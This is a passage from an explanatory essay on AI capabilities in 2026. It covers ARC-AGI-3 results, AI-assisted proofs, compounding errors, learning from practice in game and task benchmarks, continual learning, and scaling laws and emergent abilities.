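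Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. At its release in March 2026, the best verified model scored 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. That low score was puzzling because the same model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The company tripled the score by letting the model keep its reasoning from earlier moves and compress long histories.

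ARC Prize now publishes results for both arrangements. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, which uses an adapter from the model's provider, it also keeps its hidden reasoning.

| Model | Standard | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
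| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize and the December ones from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra's two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so people are still much cheaper. Turning off the model's reasoning in the standard arrangement almost doubled the cost, to about $50,000, and cut the score to 35.2%, presumably because the model made many pointless moves when it didn't work out the rules.

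Before the release, ARC Prize had guessed that AI would need many more moves than people even in the games it managed to finish. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. This is awkward for Chollet's argument, because he defines intelligence as an efficiency: how wide a range of new situations a system can handle, given its experience and prior knowledge. Judged only by the experience gained during the game, Astra was more efficient than the people. Its earlier experience is another matter. Astra's training covered far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and may have included many similar games. (Whether models keep what they learn in a game is a question for the next section.)

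In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), an early critic of deep learning, says he has campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that build symbolic models of the world. He calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now does so. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact notation for its notes. One line listed, in order, which parts of a machine to extend or retract and to what lengths.

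This partly supports Marcus's argument, since symbols are evidently useful for such games, even to a neural network. But Marcus and others usually wanted designers to build the symbolic part in, and here the symbols seem to be text that the network writes, one predicted token at a time. OpenAI has published little about how Astra works, as Marcus complains, so a hidden symbolic component is possible, though the results can be explained without one.

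Marcus doubts that the ability is robust and expects many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games in its benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones.

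### New mathematics

Mathematics is a more natural test of invention. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Models reached 94% on it by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest group of problems.

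The problems above had known answers, but AI systems have also helped solve open ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. Nobody had found either proof before, so neither can have been in the training data. Current systems therefore do more than retrieve what they have memorised.

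The systems probably did recombine known techniques, but Chollet can't defend his argument this way, because in the textbook he proposes that everything new is a recombination of a fairly small number of basic patterns. He says that what language models lack is the ability to recombine them on the spot. It is hard to think of better evidence of this ability than a proof of a famous conjecture.

A better reason for caution is that the results depended on more than the network. Mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely and explained why they mattered. Live Science's September 2026 article *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof. It also describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies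 having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the idea came from outside the system.

Automatic proof checking also helps, because it lets a system discard thousands of bad attempts. Marcus expects Astra to do best in fields where answers can be checked this way. No program can check a historian's new interpretation of the French Revolution, or a scientist's decision about which question is worth ten years of work. The mathematical results are very strong evidence that a system can solve new problems, but weak evidence that it can choose which ones to work on.

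GPT-5.6 Sol's results give reason not to treat novelty as a single scale. The model proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and in the same month it scored below 8% on games that ARC Prize had tested on ordinary members of the public. Much of that gap was due to settings, so the low score was poor evidence of a fundamental limit, and an equally low score on a future test might be too.

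### Long chains of steps

Since 2023, LeCun has argued in talks that language models are bound to fail on long outputs. Suppose that each step has a probability e of going wrong in a way that ruins the answer, and that the steps are independent. Then

P(all n steps are right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A chain of 100 steps with a 1% error rate per step succeeds 37% of the time. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% raises this to 90%, but a chain of 1,000 steps at that rate again succeeds 37% of the time. An even chance of completing n steps requires an error rate of about 0.69/n, so a task ten times as long needs an error rate one-tenth as high. If each token were a step, a chain of thought that filled DeepSeek-V4's 384,000-token limit would need fewer than two fatal errors per million tokens to have an even chance of success.

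The formula follows from its assumptions, but they don't describe how these systems work. A wrong step is often not fatal. A model that writes 17 × 4 = 64 may notice the mistake two lines later and correct it. Suppose that a chain on the right track goes wrong with a probability of 1% at each step, and that a chain on the wrong track recovers with a probability of 10% at each step. In the long run, the chance of being on the right track is

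0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

and it stays there however long the chain gets. Reinforcement learning encourages such corrections, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

Outside checks help in a similar way. A job of 100 steps, each with a 1% error rate, succeeds 37% of the time. If the job is split into ten stages of ten steps, each stage succeeds 90.4% of the time. If a program can detect a failed stage and give the model one more try, each stage succeeds 99.1% of the time and the whole job succeeds 91% of the time. Software tests and proof checkers provide such checks for code and mathematics.

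The steps also aren't equally difficult. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has a rule of thumb for tasks of the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The model always succeeds on about a third of them, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest.

That average doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a job consists of doing the same task ten times in a row. If each attempt were like a coin toss, the model would finish the job about once in a thousand tries. With METR's split into thirds, it finishes about 33% of such jobs, because it succeeds every time on a third of the tasks. Retrying also helps less than it would if attempts were like coin tosses. Ten tosses would almost certainly produce at least one success, but ten attempts at each of METR's tasks would still leave a third of them unsolved.

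Success still falls as tasks get longer, partly because a longer task is more likely to contain something the model can't do at all. If a few missing abilities cause the failures, one improvement can make many long tasks possible at once. Developers would instead need to lower the error rate of every step if the failures were random slips, as LeCun's formula assumes.

Results since 2023 are evidence against the formula as a general limit. Models now complete much longer tasks than they did then (a later section examines this trend), and the Navier–Stokes proof took agents 88 hours of work. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun acknowledges that some systems search by generating many candidates and using a second network to choose between them, but says that these are no longer pure language models. The argument may well be right about a bare model that writes one answer without checking or revising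 it, but developers increasingly use other systems for long tasks.

Compounding error also remains a serious worry wherever mistakes are permanent. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file, or sends a confidential email to the wrong person, can't fix the mistake in the next step. For actions like these, (1 − e)ⁿ is about right, and a 0.1% error rate is too high for an agent that takes thousands of them.

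### Failures that remain

A February 2026 survey by Peiyang Song of Caltech and colleagues collects cases in which language models fail at reasoning, including in some very simple situations. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* describes its findings. Over many steps, models can lose track of important information and fall back on familiar patterns from their training. They have trouble with tasks that combine several easy parts, such as a sequence of maths problems or a claim that depends on several facts. Some give a different answer when the question is reworded, and some repeat a wrong answer after the user has pointed out the mistake. Repeating a mistake in this way is a direct problem for the reply to LeCun, because a model has to recognise an error before it can recover from it.

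The survey attributes these failures to a lack of overall planning, and argues that scaling alone probably won't remove all of them. It also criticises the usual tests because a different wording can change the results, the questions leak into training data, and the score depends only on the final answer. Hidden puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 avoid most of the leakage. The other criticisms still apply, and one model's ARC-AGI-3 score moves by 30 points when its memory settings change, so its score also depends on how the test is run.

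The survey is good evidence that language models have failed in ways that people usually don't. It is much weaker evidence of how often the models of December 2026 fail in these ways, because a collection of failures doesn't show how common they are and a review of earlier research describes earlier models. The survey appeared a few weeks before the best models scored about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3.

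Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute goes further in the same article, calling chains of thought a "trick" and concluding that transformers have basically reached their limits. He is partly right, because the steps a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition showed. But chains of thought are more than a trick, because they extend what a transformer can compute, and the limits of transformers have to be judged by what they fail to do.

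Song is more optimistic than Nanni and considers neural networks "clearly part of the AGI picture". He thinks human-level reasoning may require new network designs, stronger world models and closer links to structured reasoning and physical interaction. Frieder's agents already use ordinary programs and files for some of this structured reasoning. They record which rules of a game they have confirmed or ruled out, and can consult these records long after the original moves have dropped out of the context.

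## Can these systems learn from experience as people do?

An agent's weights don't change during a game, however good its notes are. Unless somebody saves the notes and supplies them next time, the model starts the next game as if it had never played. A person who plays for an evening gets slightly better without writing anything down.

### Why the weights stay fixed

Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but they normally don't, partly because of cost. A provider runs one set of weights for all its customers, and a separately trained copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would take up about a terabyte per customer. If everyone shared a single changing copy, one customer's secrets could leak to another, and safety tests done before the release would no longer apply to the model in use. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned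 from its users, and withdrew it within a day because people had taught it to post racist messages.

There is also a technical obstacle called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, using a small network that learned to add one to a number and then lost this ability while learning to add two.

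A straight line is enough to show the problem. Suppose the model is

prediction = a × x + b

and it has learned that the answer at x = 1 is 2, with a = 1 and b = 1. We now train it on one new fact, that the answer at x = 0 is 3. At x = 0 the loss has no slope with respect to a, so gradient descent leaves a alone and raises b to 3. The new answer is right, but the prediction at x = 1 has gone from 2 to 4. The line with a = −1 and b = 3 fits both facts, so the model had room for both. Gradient descent missed that line because the loss no longer included the old fact.

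Mixing old examples in with the new ones, known as replay, fixes this and leads to the line that fits both. It also requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an alternative that penalises changes to important weights:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, a and b matter equally to the old fact. If the penalty on b is as strong as the new loss, a stays at 1 and b stops at 2, so both answers are wrong by 1. A large network has more weights that matter little to the old task and can often do better, but it still has to balance learning the new task against retaining the old one.

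The brain may use something like replay. McClelland and two colleagues argued in 1995 that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then reactivates them, so the cortex can absorb them slowly without overwriting what it already contains.

### What stands in for lasting learning

A model can learn within its context without changing any weights. If a user explains a company's abbreviations at the start of a conversation, attention makes that explanation available for every later prediction, and the model keeps everything it had already learned. But the context eventually fills up. Many systems then use compaction, which replaces the text so far with a summary. The model loses any details missing from the summary unless it has saved them in a file.

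Notes that a model saves to files can last indefinitely, but they help only if the model writes down the right things, finds them again and acts on them. A note such as "be more careful with money" is little help to a player who can't tell which purchases are careless.

Retraining does change the weights. A developer collects new documents and records of agents at work, and uses them to train the next model. Every copy of that model then benefits, whereas a person can't transfer a skill to a million colleagues overnight. But retraining can take months, the developer decides what data to include, and most of what a model is told in any one workplace never affects the weights.

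### A child's words and a model's tokens

People also seem to need far less data. Researchers commonly estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. If a token is three quarters of a word, that is about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many.

Part of the gap exists because models are expected to know things no child learns, such as the tax law of forty countries. The BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues started in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. On the challenge's tests, which concentrate on grammar and basic language understanding, the first year's winning designs beat some models trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, though the tests measure little of what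 else a 13-year-old can do.

A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network starts from random numbers. A common objection is therefore that the comparison is unfair, and that pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together. This is partly right, but evolution can't have handed down anything like a text corpus. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes for the whole body. It could supply a good learning rule, a useful layout for the brain and some innate interests. Algebra is much too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for it specifically.

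LeCun has objected in talks that counting only words understates a child's data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried around 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. But children who are born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't be the main reason people need so few words.

It is fairer to compare an adult with a trained model on a task that is new to both. Both start with extensive background knowledge, however they acquired it, so the comparison shows how much each gains from practice.

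### The same board game, over and over

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built such a comparison around Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose the game because it requires little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. The benchmark, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of the game's story, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours to play.

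A model plays these five days repeatedly. It has the rules, a tool for looking up cards, a map and a place to keep notes. The instructions say that only the final playthroughs count, so the model can experiment before then.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results in July. Across 30 playthroughs of the game, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. Newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

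The models' main tactical weakness was taking too much fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so careless play also shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than eight.

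The models also explored too little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, choosing from 32 broad types, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Although most of their playthroughs were set aside for learning, the models kept returning to the same few types.

Poor note-taking explained only part of the models' difficulty. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later, more explicit guide helped more.

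For a human comparison in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks, but two dropped out. Participants used the same game engine and had up to ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted. Epoch paid $30 an hour, plus a bonus for scoring at least 10, which it labelled "better than AI". The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

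An outside audit of the benchmark that July found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors wanted Epoch to make the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch refused, reasonably, because keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure.

Scores then jumped when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to the October update listed on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let a player bypass much of the game, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. Earlier models had used it without realising its potential, and the best human participant had also relied on it. Epoch AI nevertheless banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than the discovery of "one weird trick".

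Finding the trick was an achievement, but Astra's perfect score doesn't show whether it learned the trick through practice or by reading the card list carefully before the first game. To separate the two, Epoch compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score when it has only two games and must do well immediately. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

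Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The human figure used for comparison probably overstates people's improvement a little. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch measures their gains from their own first two games, when they knew that the score didn't count.

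July's headline was therefore out of date within about three months. The change happened without any lasting update to the weights during play, so better notes and better use of them can apparently achieve much of what many people thought required a new kind of learning.

Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, describes a study in which Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 competitive games of three types, then ran four AI agents designed to improve themselves. The students mostly moved from grabbing the largest immediate gain to looking ahead. On the measures chosen for each type of game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 students improved. The agents improved only briefly and inconsistently. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected on their games but couldn't turn those reflections into reusable changes in behaviour.

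### Better at playing, or better at learning to play?

Epoch's other game benchmark, SpireClimb, uses Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting, with Astra winning 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

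This is fast progress from one model to the next, not a single model improving with practice. The game is also nearly ten years old, so the models' training data included text about it. To test the effect of this, Epoch tried the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, against about 95% for top players. That setting is easier than the original's, so win rates on the two games can't be compared directly, but prior knowledge evidently doesn't explain all of the models' success.

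*Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a hobbyist's network that learned the same game through practice, without reading. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and trained on a desktop computer for a month. Playing one of the game's characters at the hardest setting, it won 90 games out of 100. It needed about 13.8 million games to reach that level, which would take a person nearly 1,600 years of nonstop play at an hour a game.

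Gradient descent can produce expert play from experience alone, given a fast enough simulator, but an employee learning a new job doesn't have one.

### Improving the work and keeping the lesson

Six days after Epoch reported that AI didn't improve with practice, *EdgeBench* (2026), by the Chinese company ByteDance's Seed research group, reported that it did, and in a very regular pattern. The group gave agents 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, office work and formal mathematics, and let them work on each for at least 12 hours. On the tasks for which the group recorded human effort, experts took 57 hours on average. An agent could run its own tests whenever it liked, and it could also submit its work to a hidden judge, which returned scores or comments.

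Over roughly 38,000 hours of work, the average score followed a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shape when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. A ceiling of about 54, a halfway time of 50 minutes and a β of 1.06 reproduce these numbers almost exactly. On that curve, another 60 hours would add only two or three points.

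The formula comes from a simple model of progress. Let x be the fraction of the available score that the agent has reached. Each solved part of a task helps with the unsolved parts next to it, so progress depends both on how much is solved and on how much remains:

dx / d(log t) = β · x · (1 − x)

Progress is slow when there is little to build on, fastest in the middle, and slow again when little is left. Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid.

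The fit's average R² of 0.998 is less conclusive than it sounds, because the curve tracks the best score so far, which can never fall, and averages it over many tasks. Individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39, so the data support an S-shape much more strongly than they support this particular formula. More impressively, a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within one point.

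A best-so-far score can also rise by luck. An agent that learns nothing and gets a random score between 0 and 100 on each attempt has an expected best of 50 after one attempt and 91 after ten, although its tenth attempt is no better than its first. To test for this, *EdgeBench* compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with six separate two-hour runs, each starting fresh, on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the fresh runs scored 36.1, so the agent was using its experience.

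One agent spent 12 hours reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and what it carried forward between attempts was mostly the work itself. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, but the failures did little harm because it could always return to its best version. In Earthborne Rangers, by contrast, each playthrough starts from the beginning, and the player keeps only the lessons in the notes.

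The two results are compatible because models in July 2026 were good at revising their work and bad at carrying lessons over. The difference is like that between revising one essay twelve times with an editor's comments and writing twelve essays on different subjects. A writer can do well at the first and still repeat old mistakes in the next essay. The feedback also differed, because an *EdgeBench* agent receives scores or comments on its submissions, while an EBR-bench player has to discover the objectives.

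Memory also mattered in *EdgeBench*. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000, although it could save files in both cases. Newer models also improved faster. On 18 tasks where models started with similar scores, the gain over two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and spring 2026.

### A zero for long-term memory

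*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten components, including lasting memory, taken from a leading psychological theory of human abilities. Each component contributes up to 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
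| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Storage, the ability to keep new information from one session to the next, was the only component on which both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and document search as workarounds that make a system look more general than it is.

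The total is hard to interpret because the equal weights are a convention. A system with full marks on everything else could forget each day's work overnight and still score 90%. The profile also describes models that are now more than a year old, and the EBR-bench gains since then raise a question about the zero score. If a model's notes let it improve nearly as much over ten games as a person would, calling them a workaround is partly a matter of taste. People use notebooks too, though they still remember a good deal without them.

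### Learning that changes the weights

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks memory is not the whole problem. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it does something. An animal has goals, so it can judge from experience whether an action was good and correct itself throughout its life. Since the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake those that rely on human data.

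The first part of this argument is less convincing than it used to be, because reinforcement learning gives models goals of a kind, and agents see the results of their actions during training. The second part is still convincing, because an office's habits and a customer's preferences aren't in any training set and keep changing.

Besides making networks forget old tasks, continual training can make them worse at learning new ones, as Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. They trained standard networks on thousands of small image-classification tasks in succession. The networks gradually learned new tasks less well, until they did no better than a network with a single layer. Repeatedly resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random weights kept the networks able to learn.

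Several groups have tried to make updates to language models more selective. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) used a model with a large table of memory slots, which reads only a few of them for each token. To teach it a new fact, they changed only the slots that the model read much more often for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% when they used a popular method that trains small added matrices.

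Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT (2025) had a model write its own study notes about a passage and then train on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward the notes that helped most. Without the passage in view, the model then answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Its accuracy on earlier passages still fell as it trained on new ones.

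A method from Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) turns what a model learns from its context into changes in its weights. The model makes predictions with a worked example in its context, and training then pushes it towards the same predictions without the example. Because these targets come from the model itself, they stay close to what it already does, and the model forgot much less than with ordinary fine-tuning. It learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. However, the tests covered only a handful of skills with clean examples, while a new employee's first year brings thousands of lessons, mostly unlabelled, some of which turn out to be wrong.

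## Do abilities grow smoothly as networks are scaled up?

Developers mostly give language models new abilities by training a new model, often a larger one. This is expensive, so they want to know in advance what they will get. They can forecast the new model's loss very well, but its abilities are much harder to forecast.

### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its parameters, data or computation increase. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use most of any extra computation for more parameters and to increase the data much more slowly. GPT-3, released later that year, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

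Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, most of them far smaller than GPT-3, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens for each. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had cost about the same to train. Their formula for the loss is

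L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these runs badly, and they implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed the main cause, a setting that had made their fitting program stop too early. The new fit agrees with the 20:

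L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose we start with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and repeatedly increase both tenfold.

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | – |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 | 0.176 |
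| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each row takes about 100 times as much as the one above. Each step divides the parameter term by 10^0.3478, or 2.23, and the data term by 10^0.3658, or 2.32. That removes a little over half of the remaining excess loss, so the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. The first step raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token from 8.0% to 11.9%. The limit, at a loss of E, is 16.2%.

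The last two rows extrapolate beyond the runs used to fit the formula, and they depend heavily on E. The standard error of E is 0.03, half the excess loss remaining in the last row. The original fit put E at 1.69, which differs from this estimate by twice that excess. The formula therefore gives a poor estimate of how much of a very large model's loss is still avoidable.

Getting a smooth curve also takes careful work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 study, supports Chinchilla's advice and describes two explanations for why Kaplan's differed. One is that Kaplan's team left the table of token vectors out of its parameter count. The other is the compute used by the last layer, together with training settings that did not suit every size of model.

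Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show how much those settings matter. They fitted scaling laws to networks with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law, with 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 they got an accurate one. The settings matter less in larger networks. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The smooth curve describes the best-tuned network at each size, and a badly tuned one can be well above it.

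The exact formula isn't settled either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to Chinchilla's formula that usually predicts better. In one test, both formulas were fitted to a restricted set of runs and extrapolated far beyond them, and the alternative's error was about a sixth of Chinchilla's.

### Where the exponents come from

For years, people only measured these exponents. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of the text itself to calculate the exponent for data.

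One property is how much context helps. Let Hₙ be the uncertainty about the next token for a reader who knows the previous n tokens. As n grows, Hₙ falls towards a floor:

Hₙ − H_∞ ≈ n^−γ

The other is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. If they are n tokens apart, the strength of their correlation is about n^−c. (Cagnetta and colleagues write β for c, but β already has a meaning here.)

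A network can learn to use a correlation only if it stands out from coincidence. In a sample of D tokens, coincidences produce apparent correlations of about 1/√D, so a real one is detectable when n^−c is larger than that. The greatest useful distance is then

n* ≈ D^(1/(2c))

Putting n* into the formula for uncertainty gives the scaling law:

L − H_∞ ≈ (n*)^−γ ≈ D^(−γ/(2c))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and c is 0.88, so the predicted exponent, γ/(2c), is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agree with the loss curves of networks trained from scratch. On TinyStories, ten times as much text lets a network use context from 3.7 times as far back and removes about 35% of the excess loss.

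This is an advance because the theory has no constant to adjust once γ and c are known. Measuring γ still requires a trained network, since counting every possible context is infeasible. The theory also covers only the data term. The useful context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million. Both exponents are at most half of the 0.366 in the Chinchilla formula, which describes different text, and nobody has yet derived 0.366 this way.

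*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives exponents for both data and parameters from a different starting point. The formula takes the larger of the two terms instead of their sum, so the loss depends on whichever resource is scarcer. Majumdar interprets the floor on the loss as uncertainty about information missing from the input. For example, no network, however large, can work out the name of a stranger's dog from a letter that doesn't mention it, but adding the owner's earlier letters to the context would help. Since different assumptions lead to power laws, the shape of the curve is weak evidence for any one account of learning.

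In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the smooth total loss is a sum of parts that start to improve at different times. Context from n tokens back becomes useful only after about n^(2c) tokens of training data. Eric Michaud and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar theory for skills. They assume that a network either has a skill or doesn't, that it learns the most common skills first, and that the share of tokens requiring the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(1+a). Once the network has n skills, the loss from the missing ones is roughly proportional to n^−a, so the loss follows a smooth power law even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

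### Emergent abilities

A rare skill can thus appear with almost no visible effect on the average loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). In practice, they looked for tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to some size and much better beyond it. The tasks they found included multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples.

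Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way the tests were scored. For example, a test might ask for a sum whose answer has ten tokens and give credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, passes with probability q¹⁰, which is the same formula as for compounding errors.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Exact matches |
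|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

A researcher who looks only at the last column sees almost no ability until the accuracy per token is high, and then a sudden jump. The other two columns improve steadily throughout. Schaeffer's team found the same pattern in published results, where many of the jumps disappeared when they replaced an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one.

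Their argument is about predictability, and the jumps still matter. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so users often care about exact matches. But a developer who tracks accuracy per token can see the improvement coming. Loose terminology also confuses the dispute. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it, even if it appeared gradually.

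*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests several checks before claiming that an ability jumps with scale: using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the wording of the prompt, removing its worked examples, and looking for something inside the network that changes before the score does. Some jumps pass at least the first check and still appear when the score is continuous.

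### Jumps that survive a change of score

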